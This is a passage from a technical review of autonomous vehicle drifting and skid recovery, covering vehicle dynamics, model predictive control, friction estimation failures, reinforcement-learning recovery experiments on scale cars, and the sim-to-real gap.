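The controller uses that reserve. Suppose the tail swings out a little further. The rear tyres are saturated, so they cannot push back any harder. The slip angle at the front grows too, and the front tyres pull the nose further into the bend. This makes the car rotate faster, and it spins unless the driver or computer countersteers.

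A small disturbance near an equilibrium is a mixture of two patterns, each of which grows or shrinks at its own rate. If the rear tyre curve is flat and the angles are small, the two rates multiply to −aCf/Iz, where Cf is the slope of the front tyre curve. This product is negative, so one pattern dies away while the other grows. Such an equilibrium is called a saddle point, because a ball on a saddle rolls back to the middle if pushed forwards or backwards but falls off if pushed sideways. Gan and colleagues credit Voser and colleagues with showing that drift equilibria are saddle points.

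In the 20 m drift, the growing pattern doubles about every 0.28 seconds, according to the full equations with a typical yaw inertia and with speed, steering and rear wheel speed held fixed. If a controller waits half a second to correct an error, the error more than triples.

The throttle matters as much as the steering. More drive rotates the car further into the slide, and less drive rotates it back out until the tyres regain grip and the drift ends. Steering and throttle each affect both the car's rotation and its path. With only these two inputs, the controller cannot choose all three of the car's states (speed, sideslip and yaw rate) independently.

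A controller can drift without equations written specifically for drifting. Zhao, Nguyen and colleagues simulated a car whose controller minimised lap time over repeated laps, with no instruction to drift. At a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.6, its lap time fell from 49.95 s on the third lap to 25.50 s on the twelfth, and it drifted from the eleventh lap onwards. It never drifted at μ between 0.8 and 1.2. At 1.2 it reached a similar top speed using only 48 per cent of the rear axle's grip, so the tyres were never near saturation. The controller used exactly the same model as the simulated car, which made the task much easier than controlling a real one.

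### Staying inside the envelope, or stabilising the car outside it

One way to avoid the saddle points is to use an envelope controller, which defines a region of the phase plane around the stable equilibrium and steers or brakes to keep the car inside it. According to Gan and colleagues, the usual boundaries keep the front and rear slip angles below saturation and the yaw rate below the highest that the road can sustain, about μg/V.

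At 60 km/h, μg/V falls from 30 degrees per second when μ = 0.9 to 3.4 degrees per second when μ = 0.1, and the limit on the rear slip angle of the tyre described above falls from 9 degrees to 1. An envelope drawn for dry asphalt therefore gives almost no protection on ice.

The other approach lets the car leave this region and stabilises it outside. The 20 m drift stays within the yaw-rate boundary, but its rear slip angle is 33 degrees, so a conventional envelope would exclude it, even though a good controller could hold the drift for as long as the tyres last.

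A computer drifting a car must still keep it within a limit, because some slides are impossible to recover from. Goh (2019), in *Automated vehicle control beyond the stability limits*, set this limit at the point where steering no longer controls the car's rotation. He tested a "supervisor" that changed the drift controller's commands to keep the car within the limit. In a single pair of experiments, a real car completed the manoeuvre with the supervisor and spun without it.

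The boundary exists partly because the front wheels can turn only so far. In the 20 m drift they already point 22 degrees against the bend, and on the car that Werner and colleagues used they can turn at most 34 degrees. The team could not drift this car reliably above a sideslip angle of about 37 degrees, because the controller kept commanding a larger steering angle than the car could reach.

The inner region is enough for most evasive driving, and staying within it is easier to justify because a car there tends to stabilise itself if the computer malfunctions. Controlling the car outside that region is easiest to justify when ice or a collision has already put it there.

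### Nonlinear MPC, step by step

Many drift controllers use nonlinear MPC, which is model predictive control with the curved tyre forces left in the model instead of straightened out. One cycle runs as follows:

1. **Measure.** The car establishes its position, speed, sideslip and yaw rate. The test car of the Toyota Research Institute, the carmaker's research arm, does this 250 times a second with two satellite antennas and inertial sensors.
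2. **Predict.** The computer takes a trial series of steering and drive commands and steps the equations forward to see where they would lead.
3. **Optimise.** A solver adjusts the series to reduce a numerical cost without breaking a list of constraints.
4. **Apply.** The car carries out only the first part of the series.
5. **Repeat.** A fiftieth of a second later, typically, the computer measures again and solves the problem afresh. Errors in the model therefore have little time to build up.

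The cost states what the engineers want. Gan and colleagues use a typical form,

J = Σ ‖x − x_ref‖²_Q + Σ ‖u‖²_R,

where x is the predicted state, x_ref the desired drift, and u the commands. The weights Q and R set how much each error and each command counts. Meijer, Bertipaglia and Shyrokau (2024), in *A Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Automated Drifting*, penalise errors in sideslip and yaw rate, and also fast steering. They work out the drift equilibria beforehand for many radii and sideslip angles and store them as maps. If the car strays from its path, the controller looks up a tighter or wider drift.

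Goh and colleagues include wheel speed in the model so that the solver can manage wheelspin directly. They also add a penalty for unstable sideslip at the end of the prediction. Without such a penalty, a plan can score well even though it leads to a spin just after the prediction ends.

The constraints limit the plan to what is possible or permitted. They include the equations of motion, the range and speed of the steering, the friction limit on each axle and the edges of the road. Engineers make some of them hard, so that no plan may break them, and others soft, so that a plan may break them but incurs a penalty. Soft constraints matter at the limit because, if every constraint were hard, a car that had slid slightly too far might have no plan that satisfied them all, and the solver would return nothing usable.

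Computing time limits all of this. The controller in *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which is for driving with grip, looks 5.04 seconds ahead in 40 intervals. With eight states and two inputs per interval, the solver has to find about 400 numbers in a fiftieth of a second. A shorter prediction or a cruder model would save time, but the first could miss the next bend and the second could misjudge the tyres. The problem may also have several locally best answers, and the solver can settle on a poor one.

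The actuators then take time to respond. On the Mercedes-AMG that Werner and colleagues tested, the steering lagged its command by 140 milliseconds on average and the engine torque by 280. During a 280-millisecond delay, the car in the 20 m drift travels 3.6 m and a disturbance doubles in size. Faster computing can't remove this delay, so the controller has to plan for the state the car will be in when the command takes effect.

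### From a converted DeLorean to two cars in tandem

Zhou and colleagues cite experiments from Stanford's work on racing (Laurense, Goh and Gerdes, 2017) in which a conventional path-tracking controller, working at the limit, needed an estimate of the friction coefficient, μ, accurate to within about 2 per cent. The top speed in a bend varies with √μ, so a 2 per cent error in μ changes that speed by about 1 per cent, or less than 1 km/h in the 50 m bend on dry asphalt.

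The laboratory built its drifting car, MARTY, from a 1981 DeLorean, giving each rear wheel its own electric motor. Goh's controller managed the car's path and sideslip but had no target speed. He showed that the speed settled anyway, because the tyre forces that held the drift also determined the speed. By 2019 MARTY could drift along a course almost a kilometre long, switching from side to side, at up to 50 km/h and 40 degrees of sideslip. *In complete control*, a later Stanford thesis, used a predictive controller to manage path, speed and sideslip together, and compromised among them when the car could not achieve all three.

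In February 2022, Butcher (2022) reported that the Toyota Research Institute had moved the work to a closed racetrack, where its car drifted around obstacles. According to the institute, the modified Toyota Supra computed a new trajectory every twentieth of a second. Its controller could switch smoothly from drifting to driving with grip, while taking the edges of the road into account. That transition matters more for safety than the drift does, because a car that has slid around an obstacle then has to drive on normally.

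In July 2024, two Supras drifted in tandem, at times within inches of each other. The Toyota Research Institute (2024) programmed the leading car to hold a drift along a set path, and Stanford programmed the chasing car to drift alongside without hitting it. Each car's computer recalculated its control inputs up to 50 times a second, using a tyre model that a neural network had learned from earlier runs. The institute presents the chasing car as a step towards reacting to other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. But the two cars exchanged their positions and planned trajectories by radio, which a pedestrian would not do, so the demonstration is evidence of very precise control near a moving object that cooperates.

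All these cars had extensive modifications. Meijer and colleagues tried a BMW M3 with its standard hardware, and under full automation it reached a large sideslip angle but then spun. The production steering motor, which supplies about 30 Nm for tasks such as automatic lane changes, was apparently too weak to hold the front wheels against the forces of a slide. When a human steered and the computer controlled only the drive torque, the car held 30 degrees of sideslip for several laps of a circle, on both dry and wet surfaces. The computer also calculated the steering it would have applied, which stayed within about 5 degrees of the driver's. This shows that the computer's steering commands were sensible, but it was the driver's steering that kept the car from spinning.

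### Drift controllers of 2026

Werner and colleagues drove a 2.2-tonne Mercedes-AMG GT 63 S with no human at the controls. The car had a petrol engine, production actuators and a single differential for the rear wheels. They started from Goh's MARTY controller, which doesn't use model predictive control. The controller calculates the steering and wheel speed that would produce the desired rotation and path. If it can't achieve both, it follows the path less accurately to preserve the sideslip.

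On the Mercedes, that controller failed because of the delays. In a simulation with artificial delays, the car's oscillations became catastrophic when the delay exceeded 95 milliseconds. Werner and colleagues therefore added a predictor, which uses the commands already on their way to the actuators to compute the car's state 170 milliseconds ahead. The controller acts on that predicted state. In a test on a circle, the real car's oscillations died down with the predictor, but without it they grew until the car spun. The team also added gentle braking, because the car gained speed each time it swung from one side to the other.

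The finished controller drove figures of eight on asphalt with wet, damp and dry patches. Its errors were close to MARTY's on a comparable course:

| | MARTY (electric) | Mercedes-AMG (petrol) |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of each circle | 18 m | 22 m |
| Target sideslip angle | 40° | 34° |
| Overshoot in sideslip | 5° | 3° |
| Largest distance from path | 1.4 m | 1.1 m |
| Speed | 39–50 km/h | 45–52 km/h |

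The Mercedes had an easier course, with wider circles and a smaller target angle, so the table does not show that its controller was better, but it is evidence that a computer can make a car with a slow engine drift. Werner and colleagues have not proved that the combination of predictor and controller is stable, and they have not yet tested it on arbitrary bends.

Gan and colleagues tested their controller on physical computing hardware connected to a simulated electric car, which can drive one front wheel and brake the other to create a turning moment. They give the MPC two envelopes. The outer one, a hard constraint, encloses the states from which the available steering and turning moment can still bring the car to the drift equilibrium. The inner one, a soft constraint, marks ordinary driving and makes the solver less likely to choose a normal cornering line when the task is to drift.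 Both envelopes change with speed and friction, so the controller looks them up in a precomputed table.

In a steady drift at 8 m/s, the envelopes reduced the final sideslip error from 6.0 to 1.7 degrees, but the position error grew slowly when they were used. When the road's friction coefficient μ was 0.60 instead of the expected 0.55, the car strayed at most 0.12 m from the path with the envelopes and 0.34 m without them. The paper reports no test on a road with less grip than expected.

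The turning moment also uses grip. At μ = 0.55, the largest moment the controller may request would use about 90 per cent of each front tyre's grip, leaving 43 per cent for cornering. An outer envelope calculated by assuming that the full moment and the full cornering force are available together would be too large.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Steeringless Drifting*, made a vehicle drift without steering. Its four wheels can't be steered, but each has its own motor, and the vehicle turns by driving the wheels on one side harder than those on the other. A short pulse of unequal torque starts the slide, and feedback on speed and yaw rate then maintains it. They tested the method in simulation and on a 7 kg model car at one-tenth scale. They report steady circles at a sideslip angle of about 20 degrees, and figures of eight. The model car couldn't measure sideslip directly, and the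 estimate became much less accurate in the second half of the figure of eight, so the reported angle is less certain than the drifting itself. The method could matter for a full-size car whose steering has failed or reached its limit, but tests on a 7 kg model don't show whether it would work there.

### Where these controllers break

A wrong value for friction is the best-documented cause of failure. Zhou and colleagues simulated a lap of a 2.4 km circuit that begins with a short dry section and then has patches with μ between 0.3 and 0.8. They compared an MPC that assumed a fixed value with their own controller, which estimates friction as it drives:

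| Friction assumed | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.0 throughout | Crashed after 200 m |
| 0.6 throughout | Crashed after 262 m |
| 0.3 throughout | Finished in 202.7 s |
| Estimated while driving | Finished in 153.2 s |

Both crashes happened on the first slippery patch, where μ was 0.3. An MPC that uses a μ of 0.6 there plans to take bends about 40 per cent too fast, and better optimisation can't fix this because the plan assumes grip that doesn't exist. Underestimating friction only makes the car slower, at least when it has nothing to avoid. In an emergency, it could make the controller reject a swerve that would have worked.

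*VLM-CASE* (2026) found the same pattern on snow with μ = 0.2. An MPC without information about the snow completed 6 of 18 runs and left the lane in the other 12. A version with this information slowed down before the bends and completed all 18. The uninformed controller still had the smaller average error in lane position, because each failed run ended when the car left the lane and so counted only the easy driving before that. Average tracking error is therefore a poor measure of a controller at the limit unless failures are reported with it.

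Even a correct estimate of average friction may not be enough. Meijer and colleagues measured friction variations of about 5 per cent on a proving ground that looked uniform, more than twice the error that the conventional controller in the Stanford experiments could tolerate. The computer therefore has to use feedback to correct for differences from the average.

A sudden change of surface is harder to handle, because the friction estimate is wrong just when the car needs it. Friction estimators generally fit a tyre curve to recent measurements. Once the tyre saturates, the measurements no longer lie on the curve that Zhou and colleagues fit, and further learning would make the estimate worse. Their controller monitors the slope of the measured curve, stops learning when the slope becomes too shallow, and moves its friction estimate towards a preset minimum. It lowers the estimate in steps,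 since an abrupt drop could put the car outside its new constraints and leave no permissible plan. During those steps, the controller still overestimates the available grip. Their simulated car handled a drop in the friction coefficient from 1.0 to 0.3 near the start of the lap, but they did not test this on a road.

When a drifting car slides from ice onto dry asphalt, its tyre forces can jump before its sideslip angle has time to change. A saturated tyre pushes nine times as hard on asphalt with μ = 0.9 as on ice with μ = 0.1. If only the wheels on one side reach the asphalt, the single-track model can't represent the difference in grip, because it doesn't distinguish left wheels from right.

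Tyres also change as they wear and heat up, and drifting heats them quickly. There is little evidence on how well controllers handle these changes. Zhao, Nguyen and colleagues leave tyre temperature out of their model. *Drifting with Unknown Tires* (2024), from the Toyota Research Institute, describes an MPC that updated a neural network during the drive. It could start and control a drift in a production vehicle even after changes to the vehicle had made the MPC's original model inaccurate.

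Production safety systems are a further obstacle. On the BMW, safety features in the driver-assistance interface restricted the steering that a computer could request, in addition to the limit set by the weak motor. ESC would interfere more directly, because it would respond to a deliberate drift as if it were a skid. It would brake the outer front wheel, using up grip that the drift controller needs for countersteer. The equations for a rear-driven car have no term for this braking, so steering would have less effect than the controller predicts. Switching ESC off would remove the conflict, but the car would lose the safety system with the best-established benefits. To use both ESC and drift control, a car needs a single controller for steering, drive and each brake.

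Before the tests, Werner and colleagues put their Mercedes into drift mode, which disconnects the front axle and locks the rear differential. A car that hits black ice on an ordinary journey would have to start recovering in whatever mode it was already in.

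## Does practising extreme manoeuvres make a car better in emergencies?

A driver who has practised skids on a wet track may cope better with a skid in an emergency, and engineers hope the same is true of a learned policy. Ilie and colleagues proposed the testable hypothesis that a policy that first learns to race, and to drift while racing, will recover from a loss of control more reliably than one that practises only recovery.

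The early evidence that RL works at the limits of handling came from racing games. Ilie and colleagues credit a 2021 policy with the first superhuman lap times in Gran Turismo, a realistic racing simulator. In 2022, Wurman and colleagues reported that a related system, Gran Turismo Sophy, had beaten champion players. Ilie and colleagues also describe a 2025 policy that raced a 1:8-scale car faster than expert human drivers and a state-of-the-art MPC. All of these policies were judged by speed around a track, where a policy can choose when and how to start a slide. Good lap times therefore don't show that a car would recover from a slide it didn't choose to start, such as one caused by black ice.

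### From racing to recovery

The experiment had two training stages, both in simulation with a car modelled on a 1:10-scale racer. The policy received the same 14 numbers and controlled steering and speed in both stages. Only the reward and the starting situations changed.

In the racing stage, the car drove a track and its mirror image, so that it would learn left and right bends equally well. The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts two neural networks. The actor is the policy itself, and the critic estimates how much reward the car will collect from its present state onwards. An action's advantage, A, is the amount by which its reward exceeds the critic's estimate. PPO favours actions with a positive advantage but limits how far one batch of driving can change the actor. With the usual settings it maximises the average of

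min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A),

where ρ is the action's probability under the new actor divided by its probability under the old one, and clip holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Making a good action more than 20 per cent likelier in one update therefore earns nothing extra.

For the recovery stage, Ilie and colleagues kept the racing actor unchanged and replaced the critic with an untrained one, because the old critic predicted racing rewards. They also restarted the learning rate, cleared the optimiser's record of earlier updates and increased the random noise in the car's commands. Each attempt began on the centreline of a straight lane, with up to 20 degrees of sideslip, up to 45 degrees per second of rotation and up to 45 degrees of heading error. The reward had three parts:

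- −0.01 for every step of a hundredth of a second;
- +100 for recovering, which ended the attempt;
- −50 for leaving the lane, which also ended it.

This stage lasted another 50 million steps, or about 139 hours of simulated driving.

The step penalty is only 1 point per second. Most of the incentive to recover quickly comes from discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. Ilie and colleagues appear to have kept their software's default discount of 1 per cent per step, so a recovery is worth about 37 points instead of 100 after one second, and about 13 after two.

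The car counted as recovered as soon as its state was close to normal driving, meaning that it was in its lane with at most 4 degrees of sideslip, 10 degrees per second of rotation, 5 degrees of heading error and 10 degrees of steering. Ilie and colleagues also limited how fast the sideslip and rotation could be changing, so that a car just passing through this range would not count. But the limit for sideslip is 400 degrees per second, which is fast enough to cross half the permitted range in a single step, so it excludes very little.

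### Recovering from 294 simulated skids

Ilie and colleagues tested every controller from the same 294 starting states. They combined seven sideslip angles of up to 80 degrees either way, seven rotation rates of up to 745 degrees per second (about two full turns), two speeds and three headings. Their reference controller was Stanley, a path tracker that steers according to the car's heading error and its distance from the path. Stanley does not use the brakes or throttle to help the car recover, and in these tests its target speed stayed at the starting speed.

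| Controller | Recovered, of 294 | Of the 38 that Stanley recovered | Of the other 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley path tracker | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| MPC | 43 | 34 | 9 |
| Recovery training only | 94 | 36 | 58 |
| Recovery training only, wider starts | 87 | 36 | 51 |
| Recovery training only, starts widened in stages | 92 | 36 | 56 |
| Racing training only | 95 | 36 | 59 |
| Racing, then recovery | 109 | 37 | 72 |

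The transferred policy recovered 109 times against Stanley's 38, an improvement of 186.8 per cent. It was also faster, taking 0.35 s on average against Stanley's 0.79 s on the 38 states that Stanley could handle.

That percentage is a poor measure of the value of racing practice because Stanley is a weak baseline in a skid. The MPC wasn't a strong one either. Its tyre model covered only sideways forces, so it could not plan how to use the throttle in a slide. Ilie and colleagues say they don't claim to beat the best MPC that can drift. The test of their hypothesis compares the 109 recoveries with the 94 by the policy that practised only recovery, an improvement of 16 per cent.

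The racing policy had never practised recovery, yet it recovered from 95 states, one more than the policy trained for the task. These included many of the hardest skids, in which the car is already rotating towards a larger sideslip angle, whereas Stanley recovered almost only when the rotation was already reducing the slide. A racing car has to end a drift at the exit of every corner, and Ilie and colleagues observed the racing policy using the same technique on the straight lane.

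They also tested whether the racing policy did better only because it had seen a greater variety of slides. They trained recovery-only policies on wider ranges of starting sideslip and rotation, either throughout training or in stages as the success rate rose. Both did worse than the original recovery-only policy, so wider starting ranges did not substitute for racing.

A gap of 15 recoveries is still modest evidence. Training the same policy twice with different random numbers can give different results, and Ilie and colleagues do not state how many times they repeated the training. The three recovery-only policies differed from one another by up to seven recoveries. A difference in practice time could also explain the gap. The transferred policy trained for 170 million steps in total, but Ilie and colleagues do not report how long the recovery-only policies trained.

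The transferred policy failed from 185 of the 294 states, or 63 per cent. Ilie and colleagues deliberately widened the grid until no controller could recover from its corners, so this failure rate doesn't mean that the policy would fail in most real skids. Only six of the starting states, those with no sideslip and no rotation, lie within the ranges used for recovery training, so at least 103 of the policy's 109 recoveries began outside those ranges. Two of the six already meet the definition of recovered, so every controller presumably succeeded from them.

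The car's small scale matters more for judging safety. Sliding distance grows with the square of speed, so for a car ten times as long with the same grip, equivalent speeds and times are about 3.2 times as large. The test speeds of 4 and 5 m/s correspond to about 46 and 57 km/h in a full-size car. The 2.2 m wide lane corresponds to 22 m, or about six ordinary lanes. On a real road, many of the recoveries might have ended in oncoming traffic or a ditch. A narrower lane could also change the ranking of the controllers, because a car that recovers from a skid by drifting may need more room.

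### The scale-car runs

Ilie and colleagues then retrained the policy in a simulation fitted to a physical 1:10-scale car and used it to control that car. They gave the car hard, 3D-printed tyre covers and drove it on a smooth epoxy floor, so it would slide at low speed. A recorded series of commands put the car into one of three skids before the controller took over.

| Skid | Typical sideslip | Typical rotation | Stanley recovered | Transferred policy recovered |
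|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6° | 45° per second | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Medium | 19° | 92° per second | 4 of 30 | 28 of 29 |
| Hard | 28° | 120° per second | 0 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

In the hard skid, the car also pointed about 36 degrees away from its path. Across 179 valid runs, the differences were too large to plausibly be due to chance. The policy's skill carried over from simulation to a physical car, at least on this floor.

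But these runs don't test the racing hypothesis, because none of the policies that practised only recovery drove the physical car. The advantage over Stanley could have come from RL in general rather than from racing. A motion-capture system in the room measured the car's position and motion 200 times a second, whereas a car on the road has to estimate its sideslip with its own, noisier sensors. The lane was straight and empty, and the tests didn't include a full-size car.

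### Practising the emergency itself

A skidding car usually has to avoid more than the edge of the road. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, Lee and Kong (2025) trained a policy for this situation. They based the training on an exercise for human drivers in which a moving plate in the road kicks the rear of the car sideways. In their simulator, a BMW saloon received a random kick to the left or right on a road with μ = 0.4. The simulator also blocked one or two of the three lanes at random, 30 to 70 m beyond the plate.

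The policy received eight measurements of the car's motion and 90 distances to the nearest obstacle or road edge, one for each degree of its forward view. Twenty times a second, it chose a pedal position and how fast to turn the steering wheel. To succeed, the car had to avoid hitting anything and then keep its sideslip below 1 degree for five seconds. This is much stricter than the definition of recovery that Ilie and colleagues used, which the car only had to meet momentarily.

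Trial and error alone worked badly. One wrong command in a slide can ruin the whole attempt, so a policy that acts partly at random rarely sees a success from which it could learn. Human demonstrations were not an obvious remedy, since the driver who supplied 200 of them succeeded in only about 15 per cent of test runs. Lee and Kong therefore made their policy imitate the driver selectively. For each recorded situation, a critic estimated the value Q of the driver's action and of the action the policy would have taken. The weight on imitation was

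max(Q(driver's action) − Q(policy's action), 0),

so the policy copied the driver only where the driver's action seemed better than its own. The training program also added the policy's own best attempts to the demonstrations.

| Method of practice | Success in 500 simulated runs |
|---|---|
| Imitating the driver only | 0.4% |
| Trial and error, with a reward for resembling the driver | 8.6% |
| Trial and error only | 19.0% |
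| Trial and error with constant imitation | 34.6% |
| Trial and error with selective imitation | 81.8% |

Practice helped here, but its value depended on how the policy learned from it. Lee and Kong judged that 87 of the best policy's 91 failures were crashes that no available action could have avoided. Excluding these raises its success rate to 99 per cent, though that figure relies on their judgement of what was possible.

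When Lee and Kong connected the policy to a physical steering wheel and motor and kept the rest of the car simulated, the success rate fell only slightly, to 78.2 per cent. Reducing the friction coefficient from 0.40 to 0.32 had a much larger effect, cutting the success rate to 37 per cent. They attribute this to the tyres, which could no longer supply enough sideways force even with full countersteer. They didn't retrain the policy for the lower friction, so the result doesn't show how often a policy that had practised at 0.32 would have succeeded.

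Their difficulty with trial and error suggests why racing practice might help. Ilie and colleagues' recovery reward gives a large bonus only at the end of a successful attempt. A racing reward credits progress at every step, so the policy can learn from a slide even if the car leaves the track soon afterwards. If this explanation is right, good demonstrations or a more informative recovery reward might bring the same benefit without racing, but neither team tested that.

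### Rehearsing a stunt with a language model

In *ManeuverGPT* (Azdam, Doma and Arab, 2025), a simulated car practised J-turns without any changes to a neural network. In a J-turn, a car drives backwards, swings round 180 degrees and continues forwards. One language-model program expanded the user's request, another proposed throttle, brake and steering commands, and a third checked that the commands stayed within limits. After each attempt, the language model received a description of the errors in words, such as that the car had turned 12 degrees too far, and proposed new commands.

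A saloon finished within 10 degrees of the intended direction in 90 per cent of trials and a sports coupé in 71 per cent. Their median errors were similar, at 5 and 7 degrees. The worst errors were close to 180 degrees for both cars, which left them pointing roughly the way they had started. In an emergency, such a failure would matter more than the median error.

There is little evidence that the rehearsal itself improved the driving. Azdam and colleagues report that success rose from 83 per cent in the first 60 runs to 90 per cent in the last 40, but they counted a run as a success if the system accepted and carried out the proposed commands, regardless of how well the car turned. There were ten rejections in the early runs and four in the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team's proof that the method reaches a feasible manoeuvre assumes that each round of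 feedback brings at least a fixed improvement, so it cannot show that rehearsal helps.

Some of the measurements also look wrong. At the reported peak rotation rate of about 6 degrees per second, the car would need half a minute to turn round, but the plotted manoeuvre lasts about five seconds. The most likely explanation is a mistake in the units.

Each attempt took about five seconds of computing, so a car could not rehearse like this after an obstacle appeared, but engineers could use the method to prepare manoeuvres in advance. Azdam and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal safety guarantees and has not dealt with complex traffic.

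### Choosing which emergencies to practise

Practice can help only if it resembles the emergencies that follow. Real skids vary in more ways than a simulator's designers are likely to think of, and a policy may fail in a state that never occurred in training.

Developers usually respond by varying the training conditions at random. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. The researchers trained a policy for a 1:10-scale car with a separate motor for each wheel, which took about 11 minutes with roughly 100,000 cars simulated at once. They varied the path, the tyres, the disturbances and each car's starting state. They then repeated the training several times, leaving out one kind of variation each time, and tested the policies on figures of eight with a wider range of tyres than in training.

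With all kinds of variation included, the policy succeeded in 75 per cent of 100 trials. Without varied starting states, it succeeded in only 46 per cent. Leaving out variation in tyres or in paths reduced the success rate by only two percentage points, but without varied paths the car followed its course much less accurately.

This result is compatible with the recovery experiment, even though wider starting ranges did not help there, because all the recovery policies already practised from a range of skids. Widening that range probably added many states from which no controller could recover, and a policy learns little from attempts that always fail. Some variety in the starting states appears to be essential, but too much may waste practice.

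Removing the random disturbances raised simulated success slightly, to 80 per cent. But only the policy with all the variations worked on the physical car, so the policy with the best simulated score failed there. Even the successful policy's typical position error was larger on the physical car than in simulation, growing from 14 to 22 cm on a figure of eight and from about 8 to 23 cm on a track with changing bends.

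Most emergencies also involve other road users, who don't appear in any of these drifting exercises. Since developers cannot safely stage thousands of near-crashes, many generate them by computer. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, describes one method that learns from recordings of ordinary traffic, then makes the scenes it generates more dangerous. Some of its objectives increase the risk or stop the automated car from completing its task, while others keep the scenes consistent with traffic rules and physics. In another method, most vehicles drive safely while a few try to cause a collision in a plausible way.

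A generator that searches for crashes will produce far more hostile traffic than a car normally meets. A policy trained mainly on such scenes might learn to swerve away from drivers who were about to give way. This could happen even if each scene were realistic, because the policy also has to learn how often each kind occurs. Developers can reduce the risk by including ordinary driving in the training.

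In *A physics‐informed train on synthetic and test on real method*, Jia, Cheng and colleagues check whether dangerous scenarios written by a language model match reality. They train a model on the synthetic scenes and test it on real ones. If it performs well on real data, the generated scenes must share some of the patterns that matter. The check is weakest for the most extreme events, because there are few real examples to test against.

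The generators in the survey mostly control what surrounding vehicles do, while the drifting experiments vary the state of the car and its tyres. A car that swerves to avoid a lorry and then starts to slide needs both kinds of practice. Lee and Kong's exercise comes closest to combining them, though a kick plate causes the skid, rather than the car's own evasive manoeuvre.

### What practice could make worse

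Because racing rewards speed, a policy that learned to race might drive too aggressively in an emergency. The recovery experiment offers some evidence of this. On the 38 easiest states, the racing policy took 0.97 s to recover, longer than Stanley, which Ilie and colleagues attribute to drifting habits from the track. Recovery training, the second stage, removed most of the problem by cutting the time to 0.35 s. The policy still drifted, which seems to be what helps in the harder skids.

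The recovery reward can encourage risk too. Suppose the car can either recover with certainty in 0.75 s, or try a sharper manoeuvre that takes 0.35 s but leaves the lane one time in five. With the default discount, the certain recovery is worth about 47 points and the sharper manoeuvre about 49, so training would favour the sharper manoeuvre, even though a passenger would prefer the certain recovery. Ilie and colleagues did not report such a choice, and their transferred policy recovered more often than the recovery-only policy. But a developer who prioritised reliability would need a larger penalty for leaving the lane or a weaker discount.

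Lee and Kong found a cruder example in their own training. When the policy could choose the steering angle directly, it learned to turn the steering wheel from one end of its range to the other in a single step, at up to 18,000 degrees per second, which no steering system could do. They fixed this by making the policy choose a steering speed instead, with a limit of 700 degrees per second that it could not exceed even for more reward.

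Tuning a reward for safety is also hard. In the same study, giving 50 per cent more weight to keeping away from obstacles reduced the success rate from 81.8 to 65 per cent, apparently because the policy became too cautious to complete the recovery. Halving the weight on smooth, stable driving reduced the success rate to 38 per cent.

Training a policy for slides could also make it worse at ordinary driving. If one network has to do both, new training can overwrite what it learned before. The usual solution is to keep a separate recovery policy that takes over only when the car has lost control. Ordinary driving then stays as it was, unless the car wrongly detects a skid in a normal bend.

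None of these experiments measured ordinary driving before and after the extreme practice, so it is unknown whether the practice makes ordinary driving worse, or by how much. The return to normal control is also untested. Ilie and colleagues defined recovery so that the policy could hand the car back to its usual controller, but in the physical runs the car braked to a halt instead.

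## What has to be learned on a real car rather than in simulation?

Most of the practice described so far took place in simulators, where a spin does no damage. Policies usually drive a physical car less well than a simulated one, a difference called the sim-to-real gap. The gap is hard to close near the limits of handling because the car's behaviour there depends on tyre forces, which simulators predict worst.

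*SPLIT* (Li, Huang and Li, 2026) separates the parts of a vehicle model that stay fixed from those that vary. Engineers can measure a car's mass, dimensions, yaw inertia and air drag once, and these hardly change during a drive. Tyre forces vary with the road surface, temperature, pressure, wear and load.

A small error in these forces can decide whether the car spins. If a simulator overestimates the peak force of the front tyres by 5 per cent, its predicted rate of rotation can be wrong by 10 degrees per second after one second. This figure is for a 1,500 kg car with its centre of gravity 1.35 m from each axle and a yaw inertia of 2,500 kg m², on a road with μ = 0.9. In ordinary driving, the rear tyres resist the extra rotation, so the simulated and real cars stay close. In the 20 m drift described earlier, a disturbance doubles every 0.28 seconds, so an uncorrected error grows about twelvefold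 in a second. Meijer and colleagues found that friction varied by 5 per cent on a proving ground that looked uniform, so an error of this size is realistic.

Testing the tyre by itself in a laboratory isn't enough. In *Autonomous Drifting with 3 Minutes of Data via Learned Tire Models*, Djeumou, Goh and colleagues (2023) found that the force curve of the front tyres on their test car shifted sideways as the car rotated faster. They suspect the cause is the car's suspension, which is set up for drifting and tilts the front wheels. Data from normal driving isn't enough either, because fitting the usual tyre formula accurately depends on data from the limits of handling, where driving is normally unsafe (Berrueta, Ranganathan and Chung, *Active Learning of Tire Parameters for High-Speed Autonomous Racing*).

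### Three ways to narrow the gap

System identification means fitting a model's constants to measurements from the actual car. *Learning-Based On-Track System Identification for Scaled Autonomous Racing in Under a Minute* describes a method that learned a scale car's tyre model from 30 seconds of driving and 3 seconds of computing. A neural network learns the current tyre model's errors, and the corrected model generates artificial measurements. A conventional fitting method then calculates new tyre constants from those measurements, and the cycle repeats. With noisy data, the resulting model had less than a third of the prediction error of a standard least-squares fit.

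Engineers also have to measure the delay in the car's actuators and add it to the simulator. The steering of Werner and colleagues' Mercedes, for example, lagged its commands by 140 milliseconds. The car then takes time to respond to the turned wheels, but a good vehicle model reproduces this delay by itself. Jank, Piccinini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Empirical and Learning-Based Approaches for Feedforward Steering Control in Autonomous Racing* that sideways acceleration followed the steering angle by about 90 milliseconds in a detailed simulation of a full-size racing car. At 55 m/s, its speed in one of the faster corners, the car travels 5 m in that time.

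Domain randomisation, described earlier, varies the training conditions at random. Because the simulator is wrong, this prepares the policy for a range of possible cars and roads. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues, 2025) describes how Chisari and colleagues trained a policy for miniature racing cars this way in 2021. After some further training on the physical cars, the policy performed almost as well as an MPC.

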